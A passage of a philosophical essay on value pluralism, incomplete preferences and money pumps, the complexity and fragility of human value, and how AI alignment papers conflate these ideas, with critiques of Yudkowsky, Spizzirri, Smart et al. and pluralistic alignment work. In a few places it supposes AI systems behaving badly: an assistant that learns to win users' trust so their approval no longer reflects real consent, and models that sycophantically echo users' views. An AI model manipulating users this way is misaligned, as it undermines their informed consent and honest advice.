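She pays £100 for a career she could have kept for nothing. This time each of her actions follows from her preferences and her caution, so she cannot blame an unlucky pick.

Gustafsson assumes that preferences are irrational if there is any possible situation in which they would force a person to act irrationally, even if nobody is likely to meet such a trader. His reason is that being rational shouldn't be a matter of luck. He also assumes that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what you could have kept for free, and that only the options still open to you should affect your choice, a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability.

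Gustafsson argues that completeness only requires a disposition to rank any two options if you came to compare them. You don't need to already have an opinion on every possible pair, which no human mind could hold. Similarly, a pocket calculator can work out any sum you ask for without storing the sum of every pair of numbers. This comparison would not have reassured Berlin, who denied that moral decisions could be made with a slide rule. A calculator's method is good because sums have right answers, and on the stricter reading of Berlin, some comparisons of goods don't have right answers.

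### Remembering what you turned down

Thornley proposes that people can avoid these trades by never choosing an option they like less than one they have already turned down. The woman who gave up the improved legal career for the musical one would refuse to swap the musical career for the original legal one. She would keep the musical career, which is no worse than what she started with.

The same policy protects her against the four offers. Once she has refused to pay £100, she will not pay £200. If she then turns down the free swap to music, she will not pay £100 for the same swap, so she keeps the legal career. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to law or music without any payment. Music for free is no worse than law for £100, and law for free is better, so even a cautious person should refuse.

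Thornley argues that the policy never makes anyone act against her preferences, as long as those preferences are transitive and she knows what offers are coming. Suppose she gave up A and now has to choose between B and C. The policy could only go against her preferences if it ruled out B for being worse than A and left her with C, which she likes even less than B. Since her preferences are transitive, C would then be worse than A too. She would have seen that giving up A could only lead to something worse, so she would have kept it.

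Gustafsson rejects policies of this sort because they make choices depend on the past. At the second swap, the improved legal career is no longer available, and he thinks that refusing the original one because the woman once had the improved one is like finishing a bad meal because she has paid for it. The analogy is poor because someone who finishes the bad meal does what she would otherwise prefer not to do. The woman has no preference between her two remaining options, so she loses nothing by choosing on the basis of what she once had, and she avoids a loss she can foresee.

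Broome also gives past choices a role, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He thinks that by choosing law over music, you also decide against lesser careers in music, and that you should stick to that decision if you are later offered one. You may still change your mind, even if it leaves you worse off than you could have been, provided you disown the earlier choice. He finds it puzzling when someone endorses both choices at once.

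If this defence works, it also weakens Gustafsson's other money pumps, for transitivity, independence and continuity, because they all assume that preferences are complete. He argued in an earlier article, *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016), that the money pump for transitivity fails if rational people may have incomplete preferences.

AI safety writers often claim that theorems prove any agent will choose badly by its own standards unless it maximises expected utility. Thornley went through the theorems they cite and found none that proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem identifies which preferences match expected utility, and is not about losing money. The complete class theorem is about strategies that do worse than others, but it assumes completeness. Gustafsson's arguments do not prove the claim either, because they are about what rationality requires,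 and a machine that follows Thornley's policy will keep its money whether or not the policy is rational.

### Does the ranking fill up over time?

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) makes the defence more precise. Under his rule, an agent sets aside any plans that its preferences rule out and may follow any remaining plan that was not worse than some other acceptable plan at an earlier stage. He proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. He shows that the result also holds for decisions under uncertainty and for several theories of how an agent should plan ahead. The result doesn't require full transitivity, only that the agent's preferences never form a cycle that includes a strict preference.

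One objection is that such an agent will end up acting as if its preferences were complete. After giving up the improved legal career for music, the woman refuses the original legal career whenever she is offered it, just as she would if she thought music was better. After enough choices, her history might determine what she chooses between any two options.

Petersen replies with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but we haven't learned that it prefers hay, because it could just as well have set off for the water. He also proves that past choices fill no gaps in an agent's preferences if it never meets an option it hadn't thought of. If it does meet such options, there is still a limit on how many gaps its choices can fill, however many it makes.

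One commenter on Petersen's article objected that the rule simply fills all the gaps in the agent's preferences at the start, when the agent picks its plan. This is partly right, since an agent that has settled on one plan may behave just like an agent with complete preferences from then on. How much this matters depends on why the gaps were there. If an engineer left them in to make a machine behave in a certain way, the behaviour is what counts. But a woman who chooses a career in music and sticks to it has not shown that music is the better career.

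Even if Gustafsson is right about preferences, the goods themselves may not have a complete ranking. Rabinowicz analyses value in terms of the preferences that rationality allows. On this analysis, one career is better than another if rationality requires you to prefer it, and the two are on a par if you may prefer either. Everyone could then have complete preferences, with one person preferring law and another music, even if neither career is better. No single utility function would represent the value of the careers, although each person's would represent her own preferences.

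### Berlin's claims and a single function

A single utility function can easily accommodate Berlin's claims that there are many ultimate values and that they conflict. Our traveller had four, and she could realise only one of them on Saturday. A utility function can also accommodate Berlin's rejection of the perfect whole, a state that contains every good in full. It doesn't require such a state to exist, because it only ranks the available options, and the best of these may contain rather little of some goods.

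His claim that no general procedure settles conflicts between values is also compatible with a utility function, as long as every conflict has a verdict. Someone who judges each case on its merits can write her verdicts down as numbers afterwards, but she couldn't have consulted the numbers first because they didn't exist until she had judged the cases.

Values that lack a common measure are harder to represent with a utility function. A moderate pluralist can accept a function that records only the order of a person's options, because it needs no unit of value. But if our traveller's preferences satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, there is an exact probability of reaching her friend at which waiting for the train is as good as the concert. The pluralist might fairly reply that this number measures only how the traveller chooses, and is not a quantity of anything in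 friendship or music. Even so, she would be accepting far more precision than Berlin thought moral judgment had.

If some goods are truly unranked, as Berlin claims on the stricter reading, a single function will always misrepresent them, because it has to place the clarinettist above, below or level with the lawyer, and none of these is correct.

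## Can either claim be true without the other?

If some goods are truly unranked, no single utility function can represent them. It is tempting to conclude that such goods must also be complex. But a ranking with gaps can be very easy to describe, and a ranking without gaps can be very hard to describe. To see why, we need to separate five properties that a set of values can have:

- Number: how many final values it contains.
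- Length: the size of the shortest program that gives the correct verdict on any two options. The program may answer "unranked" as well as "better", "worse" or "equally good".
- Fragility: how much value a powerful optimizer would lose by following a slightly wrong description.
- Conflict: whether having one value in full rules out having another in full.
- Unranked options: whether the correct ranking has gaps.

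The complexity claim is that even the shortest full description of human values would be long, and its defenders usually add that value is fragile. Berlin's pluralism holds that there are many values and that they conflict. On the stricter reading, it also holds that some options are unranked. Someone who accepts the stricter reading can still ask how long a description of human values would be, because a program that describes them may give "unranked" as the answer when it compares two options.

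### A thousand goods, all ranked

Suppose there are a thousand goods, numbered from 1 to 1,000, and that a future either contains a good or lacks it. To give each good a weight between 0 and 1, we toss a coin ten times and read the results as a binary fraction. The value of a future is the sum of the weights of the goods in it. A program that compares futures has to contain the weights, which take up 10,000 binary digits. Because the digits came from coin tosses, the program almost certainly can't be much shorter than that. Yet every future's value is a single number, so any two futures can be compared.

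The thousand goods need not conflict either. If they can all exist together, the best future contains every one of them in full, which is the kind of perfect whole Berlin thought incoherent. So values can be complex even if Berlin is wrong about conflict and unranked options.

In that case, though, a machine would not need the weights, because the short instruction "Produce all thousand" leads to the best future. The weights matter only if the goods compete. Suppose the machine can produce just 100 of them. The best 100 have an average weight of about 0.95. A machine that doesn't know the weights and picks 100 goods at random will average about 0.5, roughly half the value it could have achieved. Yudkowsky mentions 90 per cent of the potential value as an adequate amount, "or even 20%", and random picking exceeds the lower figure.

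If the machine has the first two binary digits of each weight, it can identify the roughly 250 goods that weigh at least 0.75. A random hundred of these will average about 0.875, or 92 per cent of the best possible result. The machine achieves this with a fifth of the information, so these values are complex but not fragile.

### Two goods and no exchange rate

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that duty and self-interest rest on different basic principles, neither reducible to the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two irreducible values like these are enough to argue that some options are unranked, without a long list of values.

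A simplified version of Sidgwick's case shows how short the description can be. Suppose only two things matter, a woman's own hours of pleasure and other people's, and nothing determines how many of her hours are worth one of theirs. The complete rule, which a programmer could write in one line, is that one option is at least as good as another if it contains at least as many hours of each kind. This rule does not rank five hours for her and three for others against three for her and five for others.

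Real duties are much harder to describe than hours of pleasure, so a realistic version of Sidgwick's case might also be complex. But the complexity would come from the definition of duty, not from the missing exchange rate, which takes up no space in the program.

Gaps in a ranking can make its description shorter. Without the weights of the thousand goods, we can still say that one future is better than another if it contains everything the other does and something more. That rule uses none of the 10,000 digits, and it leaves most pairs of futures unranked.

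### One good with a long definition

The complexity claim can be true even if there is only one value. A monist could believe that worthwhile happiness is the only thing that matters and still agree with Yudkowsky that defining it would take a long series of facts about consciousness, true belief and real friendship.

A critic may question whether this is really monism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Ruth Chang's view that a monist with a very simple account of the good will struggle to explain how complicated our choices are. But a monist who admits that the good is complex comes closer to being a pluralist. If worthwhile happiness includes truth and friendship, the critic may say, then truth and friendship are further values under a single name.

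A monist's definition of valuable happiness contains more than one value only if its parts have value on their own. Its length doesn't settle the question, since a rule for recognising pictures of cats is also long, but a cat is still one kind of animal. Suppose a man holds a true belief that makes nobody happier, now or later. If his knowing the truth is good anyway, truth is a separate final value and the monist is mistaken. If it has no value, truth is only a condition that happiness must meet to be valuable, and the monist can add any number of such conditions without adding a second value.

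Nor does having many values make a description long, if each has a one-line definition and a simple rule combines them.

### Ten units of liberty and equality

Berlin liked to describe compromises as amounts. In a passage reprinted in The Great Ideas (2022), he recommends "So much liberty for so much equality". To take this more literally than he would have liked, suppose a government has ten units to divide between liberty and equality, and each is fully realized at ten units. Then (7, 3) means seven units of liberty and three of equality. The perfect whole, (10, 10), is out of reach because it would take twenty units.

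Suppose first that there is an exact rule, which scores each division by the square root of liberty times equality. If liberty gets *L* units, equality gets 10 − *L*, and their product is

*L* × (10 − *L*) = 25 − (*L* − 5)².

The square is never negative, so the product is largest when *L* is 5. The best division is (5, 5), which scores 5, while (7, 3) scores about 4.6 and (10, 0) scores 0. The government has an optimum, an option at least as good as every other available, but that option contains only half of each good.

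Choosing the optimum can still involve a loss, as when the mayor gives up a forest for a highway. A government that moves from (4, 4) to (5, 5) loses nothing, but one that moves from (7, 3) to (5, 5) gives up two units of liberty to improve its score.

Now suppose there is no exchange rate, so one division is better than another only if it has more of one good and no less of the other. If the government may leave units unused, it has 66 options in whole units. Of these, 55 leave something unused, and each is worse than an option that spends one more unit. The other 11, from (0, 10) to (10, 0), use everything. No option is better than any of these, because more of one good would mean less of the other. The government can therefore avoid waste, but no division is best. Limits on the weight each good may have, like those in a set of utility functions, would narrow the choice, perhaps to (4,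 6), (5, 5) and (6, 4).

Berlin's argument against the perfect whole therefore leaves open whether there is an optimum. A writer in the Mises Review makes a similar point against the political theorist John Gray, who had defended Berlin. Someone can believe in a highest form of life because they think some value outranks the rest, without thinking that this life includes every value. Aristotle arguably ranked a life of contemplation highest, and he could still have agreed that nobody can live a fully active life and a fully contemplative one at once.

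If (10, 10) became available, it would be better than every other division even without an exchange rate, because it has more of at least one good and no less of the other. The options (7, 3) and (3, 7) would still be unranked, but nobody would have to choose between them. So a missing exchange rate, like missing weights among the thousand goods, is a problem only when goods conflict.

The same example shows that values can be fragile without being complex. The square-root rule fits on one line, but because it multiplies the two goods, a machine that leaves out equality will choose (10, 0), which has a true score of 0. A machine that includes both goods but gives liberty slightly too much weight might choose (6, 4), which scores 4.9, only 2 per cent below the best possible score.

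### Would abundance end the conflict?

In the example, liberty and equality conflict because the government has only ten units. With twenty, it could have both in full. If all conflicts between values were like this, the perfect whole would require more resources but would be coherent. But Berlin wrote in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, "That we cannot have everything is a necessary, not a contingent, truth."

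In a thesis on Berlin's pluralism and liberalism, Boutland (2017) separates conflicts that lie in the nature of the values from those that depend on facts about human lives, such as how long it takes to become both a good soldier and a good athlete. A harder case is a person whose lifetime of mastering self-denial has destroyed their capacity to appreciate certain kinds of beauty. More years would not restore that capacity, but pursuing the two goods in a different order might have helped, since someone with enough time could enjoy music for a century and then renounce it.

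Other conflicts would remain no matter how much time or wealth people had. Frankena's list of goods, for example, includes both security and adventure. If a real adventure requires danger, nobody can be wholly secure while having one. A defender of harmony might say that someone with a safe childhood and an adventurous youth has had both goods. But that person has not had both in full if having a good in full means never being without it.

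Liberty and equality are a less certain case. Boutland thinks they usually conflict but do not have to. On an island whose people never wanted to dominate one another, nobody would interfere with anybody, and everyone would live as equals. If full equality requires only that nobody dominates anyone else, these islanders would have both full liberty and full equality. If it also requires that nobody be free to dominate others, some rule would have to take that freedom away, and full liberty would be impossible. Whether the conflict is conceptual depends on which of these we mean by "equality".

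In his 1988 address in The New York Review of Books, Berlin said that people who imagine a world without such conflicts give the names of the values meanings that "are not ours". This may be true of some utopias, but he needs more argument to apply it to all of them. We understand the story about the islanders, and they seem to have liberty and equality in a familiar sense. If Berlin refused to count any harmonious values as ours, he would make harmony among our values impossible by definition.

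Barlow (2013), in *Value Monism and its Consequences*, distinguishes two ways of believing that values harmonize. Some people might think that all human values, just as they are, can be maximized together. Others reinterpret values, or discard some, until those that remain fit together. Berlin's conceptual argument defeats the first view more easily, but Barlow finds it hard to think of any philosopher who holds it. To defeat the second, Berlin has to show that the reinterpretation leaves out something of value, and he and Ronald Dworkin disagree about whether it does.

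Berlin (1996) wrote in *A Philosophical Self-Portrait* that if ultimate values are incompatible, a perfect world that combines them all "cannot be conceived, let alone exist". One pair of goods that conflict by their nature is enough to rule out such a world. Spontaneity and careful planning are probably such a pair, even if liberty and equality are not.

Berlin was not always so confident. *The One and the Many*, a review in First Things, notes that he occasionally called the perfect society incoherent only "in terrestrial terms". This is an odd qualification for a conceptual truth, since something conceptually impossible, such as a square circle, would be impossible in heaven too. Perhaps he meant that heaven might contain goods we have no idea of. That would fit his remark about meanings and leave his claim about the goods we do know unaffected.

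### How one claim can be evidence for the other

The examples show that neither claim implies the other, but the truth of one could still make the other more likely.

A long list of final values makes a perfect whole less likely because it contains many pairs that might conflict. Twenty-four goods form 276 pairs. If each pair had a 1 per cent chance of conflicting by nature, independently of the others, the chance that none of them did would be 0.99²⁷⁶, or about 6 per cent. This is only an illustration, since the 1 per cent is invented and real conflicts are not independent. The result depends on the number of values, not the length of their description, so a monist with one good has no pairs that could conflict, however long the definition of that good is.

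A closer link runs from Berlin's pluralism to complexity. In *Pluralism and Liberalism* (1994), Berlin and Williams answered the political theorist George Crowder, who had argued that a pluralist's reasons cannot settle a choice between values. They replied that he had confused the obviously true idea that reason does not require the same value to win every conflict with the obviously false idea that reason can give no guidance in any particular conflict. In their view, justice should often prevail over loyalty, but sometimes loyalty should prevail, and reasonable people can discuss each case and may come to agree.

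If they could reach a correct verdict in every case, and the verdicts were transitive, the ranking would be complete even though the values had no common measure. But if no general rule produced the verdicts, the only way to write the ranking down might be to list them all. For a thousand separate conflicts between justice and loyalty, with no pattern to the verdicts, the list would take a thousand binary digits, which is close to the complexity claim.

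Berlin and Williams concluded that practical decisions "could not in principle be made completely algorithmic". This is too strong for a fixed list of cases, because a program can look up the verdicts. Their claim is more defensible if it means that any adequate program would be about as long as the list, or that new kinds of cases that no program covers will keep arising. The first reading is roughly what Yudkowsky believes, and the second is a stronger claim than his.

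However, their evidence does not rule out a short rule. They point out that a value can have more weight in some circumstances than in others, but this is also true under the square-root rule, which is one line of arithmetic. At (5, 5), a small gain in liberty is worth an equal loss of equality. At (2, 8), where liberty is scarce, the same gain is worth about four times that loss.

Many pluralists say we settle such conflicts by practical wisdom, an ability to see the right answer without deriving it from a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who thought this ability shows itself in individual decisions rather than in general principles. The entry also warns that the ability can look like a kind of magical vision. If wise people cannot state a rule, that is only weak evidence that no short rule exists, because people also speak grammatically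 without being able to state the rules of grammar.

The way goods combine is better evidence. Chang argues that adding pleasure to a life may not make it better, even if nothing else changes, because the pleasure can upset the balance with the life's other goods. If she is right, 24 goods need more than 24 weights. A separate adjustment for each pair would add 276 numbers. If every combination of goods had a value unrelated to the rest, the description would need nearly 17 million entries (2²⁴), one for each combination. Human values surely have more pattern than that, but if goods do not have fixed weights, a complete ranking will probably take longer to describe.

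The evolutionary argument for complexity may also give some support to unranked options. If we evolved separate desires for separate reasons, we need not have evolved a way to weigh every pair of them against each other. We must have evolved a way to weigh some pairs, because an animal that could not choose between eating and running away would not have lived long. But our ancestors never had to weigh scholarship against freedom of the press. Even where the brain has a way of making such choices, it may determine only what we pick, not which option is better.

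Using the evolutionary argument this way risks counting it twice. When two desires evolved separately, there may or may not be a fact about how much of one is worth how much of the other. If there is, and it follows from nothing else, a complete description of our values has to include it and is longer as a result. If there isn't, some options may be unranked, but the description needs one number fewer. So for any particular pair, evidence that there is no such fact is evidence against that extra piece of complexity.

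## Where do writings on AI alignment run the two claims together?

If neither claim implies the other, an argument from one to the other needs an extra premise. Alignment writers often leave it out. They may count the things people value when they mean to measure how long a description of those values would be, or cite Berlin on conflicts between values when they are discussing disagreement between people. Some of their conclusions still hold once we separate the two claims, though often for a different reason from the one they gave.

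### From many goods to a long description

In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky offers Frankena's list of goods as an "intuition pump", an example that makes a claim feel plausible before anyone has argued for it. He observes that we seem to value "a fair number of things that aren't reducible to each other", which is value pluralism in the basic sense. He then writes that "the way things seem is the way they are", by which he means that the list won't fit into one page of Python code. But here he has moved from the claim that the goods don't reduce to one another to the claim that they take long to describe.

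In between, he argues that a powerful machine built to maximise happiness would leave out freedom, which is also a point about the number of values. Imagining such a machine is a good test of whether freedom is a separate final value. But the test would give the same result for people who cared about exactly two things, hours of pleasure and hours of freedom, and a one-line rule could describe what they wanted.

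The charge of confusion is only partly right, because Yudkowsky also says that many items on the list seem to lack simple definitions. This reason is about description length, and it would apply equally to a list with one item. He also doesn't confuse complexity with the rest of Berlin's pluralism. He doesn't say that values lack a common measure, and he assumes throughout that an AI's goals can take the form of a utility function.

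### Many values and a single number

A LessWrong discussion went further, from complexity to the claim that no single number can measure value. It concerned a well-known thought experiment in which you must choose between torturing one person for fifty years and putting a speck of dust in the eye of each of 3^^^3 people. That number is a tower of exponents more than seven trillion 3s high. If every speck is bad by some fixed amount, however small, the specks together are worse than the torture.

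*Complexity of value has implications for Torture vs Specks* objected that this reasoning puts all human experience on one line from pain to pleasure. It argued that because value is fragile, value has more than one dimension and "isn't simply an integer". Comparing torture with specks might therefore require hypercomplex numbers, which have several components.

A reader replied that complexity of value "does not mean that human utility is multidimensional", only that the utility function is complicated. Freedom, happiness, love, beauty and fun are five values, but nobody can use that list to make a choice until some rule ranks the options. The rule might add an option's five scores together or take the lowest, and either way the result is a single number.

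This reader distinguished the two claims, but some who replied assumed too much in the other direction. One said that although we care about many things, the utility function puts them on a single scale. A utility function would do that, but this doesn't show that human values have one. Another reader was more careful and allowed that utility is usually a poor model of human values.

Complexity doesn't help with the original dilemma either. Suppose the torture counts as a trillion units of harm and a speck as one. The specks are worse if we add up the harm, but the torture is worse if we judge each outcome by its worst-off person. Both rules are short, so the answer depends on how we combine harms to different people, not on the length of the rule.

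The author later admitted to having gone "off the rails". The post should have said only that we don't yet know the correct way to reason about human values, and so should trust our conclusions less. That is a fair lesson from complexity, though it applies equally to people who would choose the specks. It also assumes that a correct way exists, and one reader asked why the author was so certain of this.

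The idea that a single number means a single value also appears in academic work. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied what alignment researchers assume about values. They collected 576 papers that cited four influential papers on AI value alignment between 2016 and 2024, and kept the 94 that dealt with value alignment in more than a cursory way. Two of the study's authors read each paper and answered thirteen questions about it, such as whether it defined values, whether it used utility maximisation, and whether its view of value was monist or pluralist.

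| Question | Finding | Agreement between readers |
|---|---|---|
| Does the paper define values? | 79% do not | 75% |
| Are values measurable? | 90% treat them as measurable | 89% |
| Preferences or principles? | 82% use preferences, 9% principles | 86% |
| Does it use utility maximisation? | 87% do | 84% |
| Does it say whose values? | 91% name no specific group | 80% |
| Do values change? | 53% treat them as static | 51% |
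| Monism or pluralism? | – | 54% |

Smart and colleagues report overall agreement of around 85 per cent, but the fifteen figures they list average about 70 per cent. Agreement on monism and pluralism was only slightly better than chance, at 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Their definitions may explain some of this. They describe monism as the view that a single value explains all others, and say that it "corresponds with utilitarianism, economic utility and rational choice theory". Utilitarians who care only about happiness are monists, but economists need not be, since a utility function can represent the choices of someone with a dozen final values. A reader who finds a utility function in a paper that discusses both honesty and kindness could reasonably classify the paper as either monist or pluralist.

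They apply the same definition to the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values and call it "ultimately monistic". In that theory, people everywhere share a fixed set of values, which can conflict, and each person settles the conflicts by ranking the values by importance. The theory is still pluralist if none of these values is good only for the sake of another, even though each person ranks them.

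Most of the paper's results still hold after the correction, because the paper asked about utility maximisation and monism separately. The 87 per cent figure shows which mathematical tools researchers use, but it doesn't support the paper's claim that anyone who uses these tools must believe that values are monist. The paper's complaint that researchers rarely say what values are, or whose values they mean, is better supported.

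### From a missing measure to a missing ranking

Some arguments start from Berlin and try to show that no utility function can be right. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, a paper whose first version appeared in December 2025, argues that no fixed statement of human values can reliably keep a powerful AI aligned. Part of the case is that facts about what people choose don't settle what they ought to choose. Another part is that an AI changes the world in ways its designers' concepts did not foresee. The part that relies on Berlin goes roughly like this:

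1. No common measure ranks liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values on a single scale.
2. A utility function puts all states of the world in a complete order.
3. Value pluralism denies that such an order exists.
4. So no consistent utility function can represent human values completely.

The third step does not follow from the first, because the first is about values and the third is about states of the world, which contain different amounts of many values. On the moderate reading of Berlin, people can compare two such states on their merits without a common measure. If they could do this for every pair, and their verdicts were transitive, a utility function could represent those verdicts. Spizzirri's argument depends on the stricter reading, on which some pairs have no ranking, but Spizzirri doesn't defend that reading against the moderate one.

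According to Spizzirri, anyone who tries to build the function must weight the values arbitrarily, switch between inconsistent orderings, or leave some values out. Spizzirri overlooks another option, which is to judge each case separately and write down the results. Spizzirri also assumes that values without fixed weights can't be ranked. The square-root rule for liberty and equality gives neither good a fixed weight, yet it ranks every division.

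Spizzirri's main example is an online content moderation system that has to balance free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy. Spizzirri writes that "no weighting resolves all conflicts without sacrificing something that matters". That is probably true, but it shows only that the values conflict. The mayor who builds a highway through a forest also sacrifices something that matters, and the highway may still be the better choice.

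Spizzirri accepts that a machine can represent unranked options by keeping a Pareto frontier, the set of options for which no alternative is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. But the machine must eventually act, and Spizzirri thinks it can do so only by weighting the values after all, choosing arbitrarily, or asking a human every time. On this view, a machine that chooses arbitrarily can't be called aligned with human values. But if neither of two options is better, a machine can pick one without making a mistake about value or implicitly weighing them against each other. We might still not want a machine to make that choice for us.

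A narrower version of the argument works. In an assistance game, a machine treats a person's utility function as unknown and tries to learn it from what the person does. Spizzirri points out that being unsure which utility function someone has is different from being unsure whether they have one. If some outcomes are unranked, the machine is trying to learn a function that doesn't exist, and more data will not help.

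Spizzirri's argument about changing concepts doesn't depend on Berlin's pluralism. A company might train an assistant to get users' consent before acting, and define consent as explicit approval. Years later, users approve things they would once have refused, because the assistant has learned to win their trust. The definition now misses the important difference between this approval and approval the assistant did not influence. This problem is much closer to the complexity claim, because the definition was too short to cover the conditions the assistant helped create.

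### When different people want different things

Both claims are often mixed with a third idea, that different people and cultures hold different values. Suppose one man cares only about pleasure and his neighbour cares only about knowledge. Each man's values are easy to describe and give him a complete ranking of options, but the two disagree about how to spend a joint inheritance. Now suppose the people of a town are identical, all love justice and mercy, and can't decide what to do with a thief. They don't disagree with each other, but they still face the conflict between values that Berlin described.

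Disagreement can also produce something that looks like a missing ranking. Suppose three neighbours vote on what to build on an empty plot:

- The first ranks the park above the library and the library above the pool.
- The second ranks the library above the pool and the pool above the park.
- The third ranks the pool above the park and the park above the library.

Two of the three neighbours prefer the park to the library, two prefer the library to the pool, and two prefer the pool to the park. These majority preferences form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them, although each neighbour has a utility function. The economist Kenneth Arrow generalised this kind of difficulty in his impossibility theorem about voting. We can't infer from it whether parks and libraries have a common measure.

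In *Embracing Contradiction*, Dai and Xiao (2025) defend using several incompatible measures of fairness to judge an AI system. (This is Gordon Dai, not the Wei Dai who questioned whether value is complex.) They say each measure expresses how some person or group understands fairness. People from individualist cultures tend to want rewards in proportion to contribution, while people from collectivist cultures put more weight on equality and need. Within a page, Dai and Xiao move from this disagreement to the claim that diverse human values are "always inconsistent with each other", and they cite Berlin, who said that only some values conflict.

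Their example makes a better case for conflict than their appeal to culture does. Suppose a bank's program predicts which loan applicants will default, and it is equally reliable for two groups of 100 people. In both groups, it flags 80 per cent of those who would default, and 80 per cent of the people it flags would default. In the first group, 50 people would default. The program flags 40 of them, along with 10 of the 50 people who would repay, so it wrongly flags 20 per cent of those who would repay. In the second group, 20 people would default. The program flags 16 of them, along with 4 of the 80 who would repay, or 5 per cent.

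The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that this is unavoidable, as Dai and Xiao explain. If *p* is the share of a group who would default, then

share of reliable borrowers wrongly flagged = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (share of flags that are wrong)/(share that are right) × (share of defaulters caught).

When *p* differs between groups, the program can't match all three error rates unless its predictions are perfect. A banker who wants to be fair in all these ways then has conflicting aims, even if everybody in the country agrees with her. So the example supports Berlin's claim that values can conflict within one person, without cultural differences.

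However, it supports only that claim. The conflict disappears if the groups default at the same rate, so it depends on facts about the world and not only on the meaning of fairness. The conflict can also be mild. Dai and Xiao cite a study of 18 real datasets that found many models that nearly satisfied several of the measures at once. The arithmetic also doesn't show that the banker could not rank the programs open to her.

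Smart and colleagues include disagreement in their definition of pluralism, writing that it "recognizes that values are culturally relative". Berlin rejected this description of his view. If values held only within a culture, a pluralist could not say that a society which sacrifices all liberty to order has lost something of value, whatever its members think.

Spizzirri also shifts from incommensurability to disagreement between people when discussing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Spizzirri argues that because raters hold different values, averaging their ratings forces incommensurable values onto one scale. But people can disagree even when their values share a unit, as when two raters who care only about money disagree about how to divide £100. Averaging may well be unfair to the minority, but to show that it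 also mishandles incommensurable values, Spizzirri would have to look at conflicts that a single rater faces.

The same shift is common in recent papers. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes work on AI for people with differing values as recognizing "the inherent incommensurability of human values". *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) defines pluralism by what happens when reasonable people disagree, and cites Berlin and Bernard Williams for that definition. It sensibly advises that an AI should not hide a disagreement with a user by repeating the user's view back to them. This advice offers little to a user who is torn between two views, because that user has no settled view for the AI to disagree with.

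*Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) more carefully separates moral conflict from variation between cultures. It treats deep and sometimes tragic conflicts as a feature of moral life itself, and addresses cultural variation by distinguishing universal values from local ones.

### Three kinds of pluralistic alignment

Most work that calls itself pluralistic alignment is about disagreement between people. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, gave the field much of its vocabulary by defining three ways in which a model could be pluralistic. Suppose users ask whether an artist may neglect his family for his work:

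- An Overton pluralistic model sets out every reasonable answer. The name comes from the "Overton window", a term for the range of opinions that a society finds acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if there is some evidence for it, though not conclusive evidence, or if many people would agree with it.
- A steerably pluralistic model answers from whatever perspective the user asks for, such as that of a particular religion or moral theory.
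- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some population would. If 70 per cent of the population would say no, the model says no 70 per cent of the time.

Sorensen and colleagues suspected that the usual alignment training made models less pluralistic in the distributional sense. They compared models' answers to survey questions with those of real populations, using a measure on which 0 means identical distributions. After alignment training, the distance between Google's Gemma model and American respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52, and its distance from Japanese respondents rose from 0.33 to 0.51. Nearly all the models they tested moved in the same direction, though one version of GPT-3 became more humanlike on a personality test. These models are now old, and Sorensen and colleagues called their evidence initial.

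None of the three definitions is about Berlin's problem, and the distributional one cannot be used to detect it. If half the people in a population were sure the artist may leave and half were sure he may not, a survey would show an even split. It would show the same split if everyone were torn and answered by tossing a coin. Even if a model matched the survey perfectly, we could not tell from it which population it represented.

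Steering a model doesn't remove the conflict either. The paper suggests that a hard case may have only one faithful answer once we choose an ethical framework, and that the answer may become ambiguous again if we choose a whole population instead. But a framework that includes both art and family as ultimate values can leave the case just as hard. An Overton answer would help a torn person more, since it would at least set out the reasons on each side.

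The paper draws these distinctions more clearly than many who cite it. It lists political pluralism, for which it cites Berlin, separately from value pluralism, and its stated main concern is with differing ideas, perspectives and values. It also proposes tests that score a model on how well it can trade off objectives, and acknowledges that such tests, like "most of machine learning", conflict with the view that values are incommensurable. This slightly overstates the conflict, since a moderate pluralist also makes trade-offs and only denies that a general rule fixes the terms.

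The confusion may arise partly because the same mathematics can be used to combine different values or different people's judgments. In one proposal, a "jury" of people scores each answer, and a formula combines the scores into one number. A setting in the formula determines how much inequality between the scores matters. Suppose two jurors give one answer 9 and 1, and another answer 4 and 4. At one extreme, the formula takes the average, and the first answer wins by 5 to 4. At the other, it takes the lowest score, and the second wins by 4 to 1. In between, it can take the square root of the product, and the second wins by 4 to 3. If we replace the two jurors with liberty and equality, the numbers stay the same. But the reasons for choosing a setting change, because only people can complain of unfair treatment.

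Later researchers have mostly developed the three definitions. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as a form of steering, because personalisation fits a model to one user's values. An early system for Overton pluralism combined a general model with several others trained on particular communities, and needed a further model to summarise their views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to cover the range of views by itself. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) accepts the case against averaging everyone's preferences, but would allow pluralism only above an "objective floor" that no user or culture may lower.

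*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes another option, in which different groups set their own targets for an AI and nobody has to combine them. This could remove much of the disagreement between groups that can live apart. But people within each group would still have to decide what to do when their own values conflict.

### Who chooses, and on what authority?

In a 2024 talk, *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh said she had reviewed many pluralistic alignment projects and found that a lot of them were "not at all rooted in any theoretical understanding of value pluralism". Researchers seldom justify which values they choose, whom they ask, or how they measure and combine the answers.

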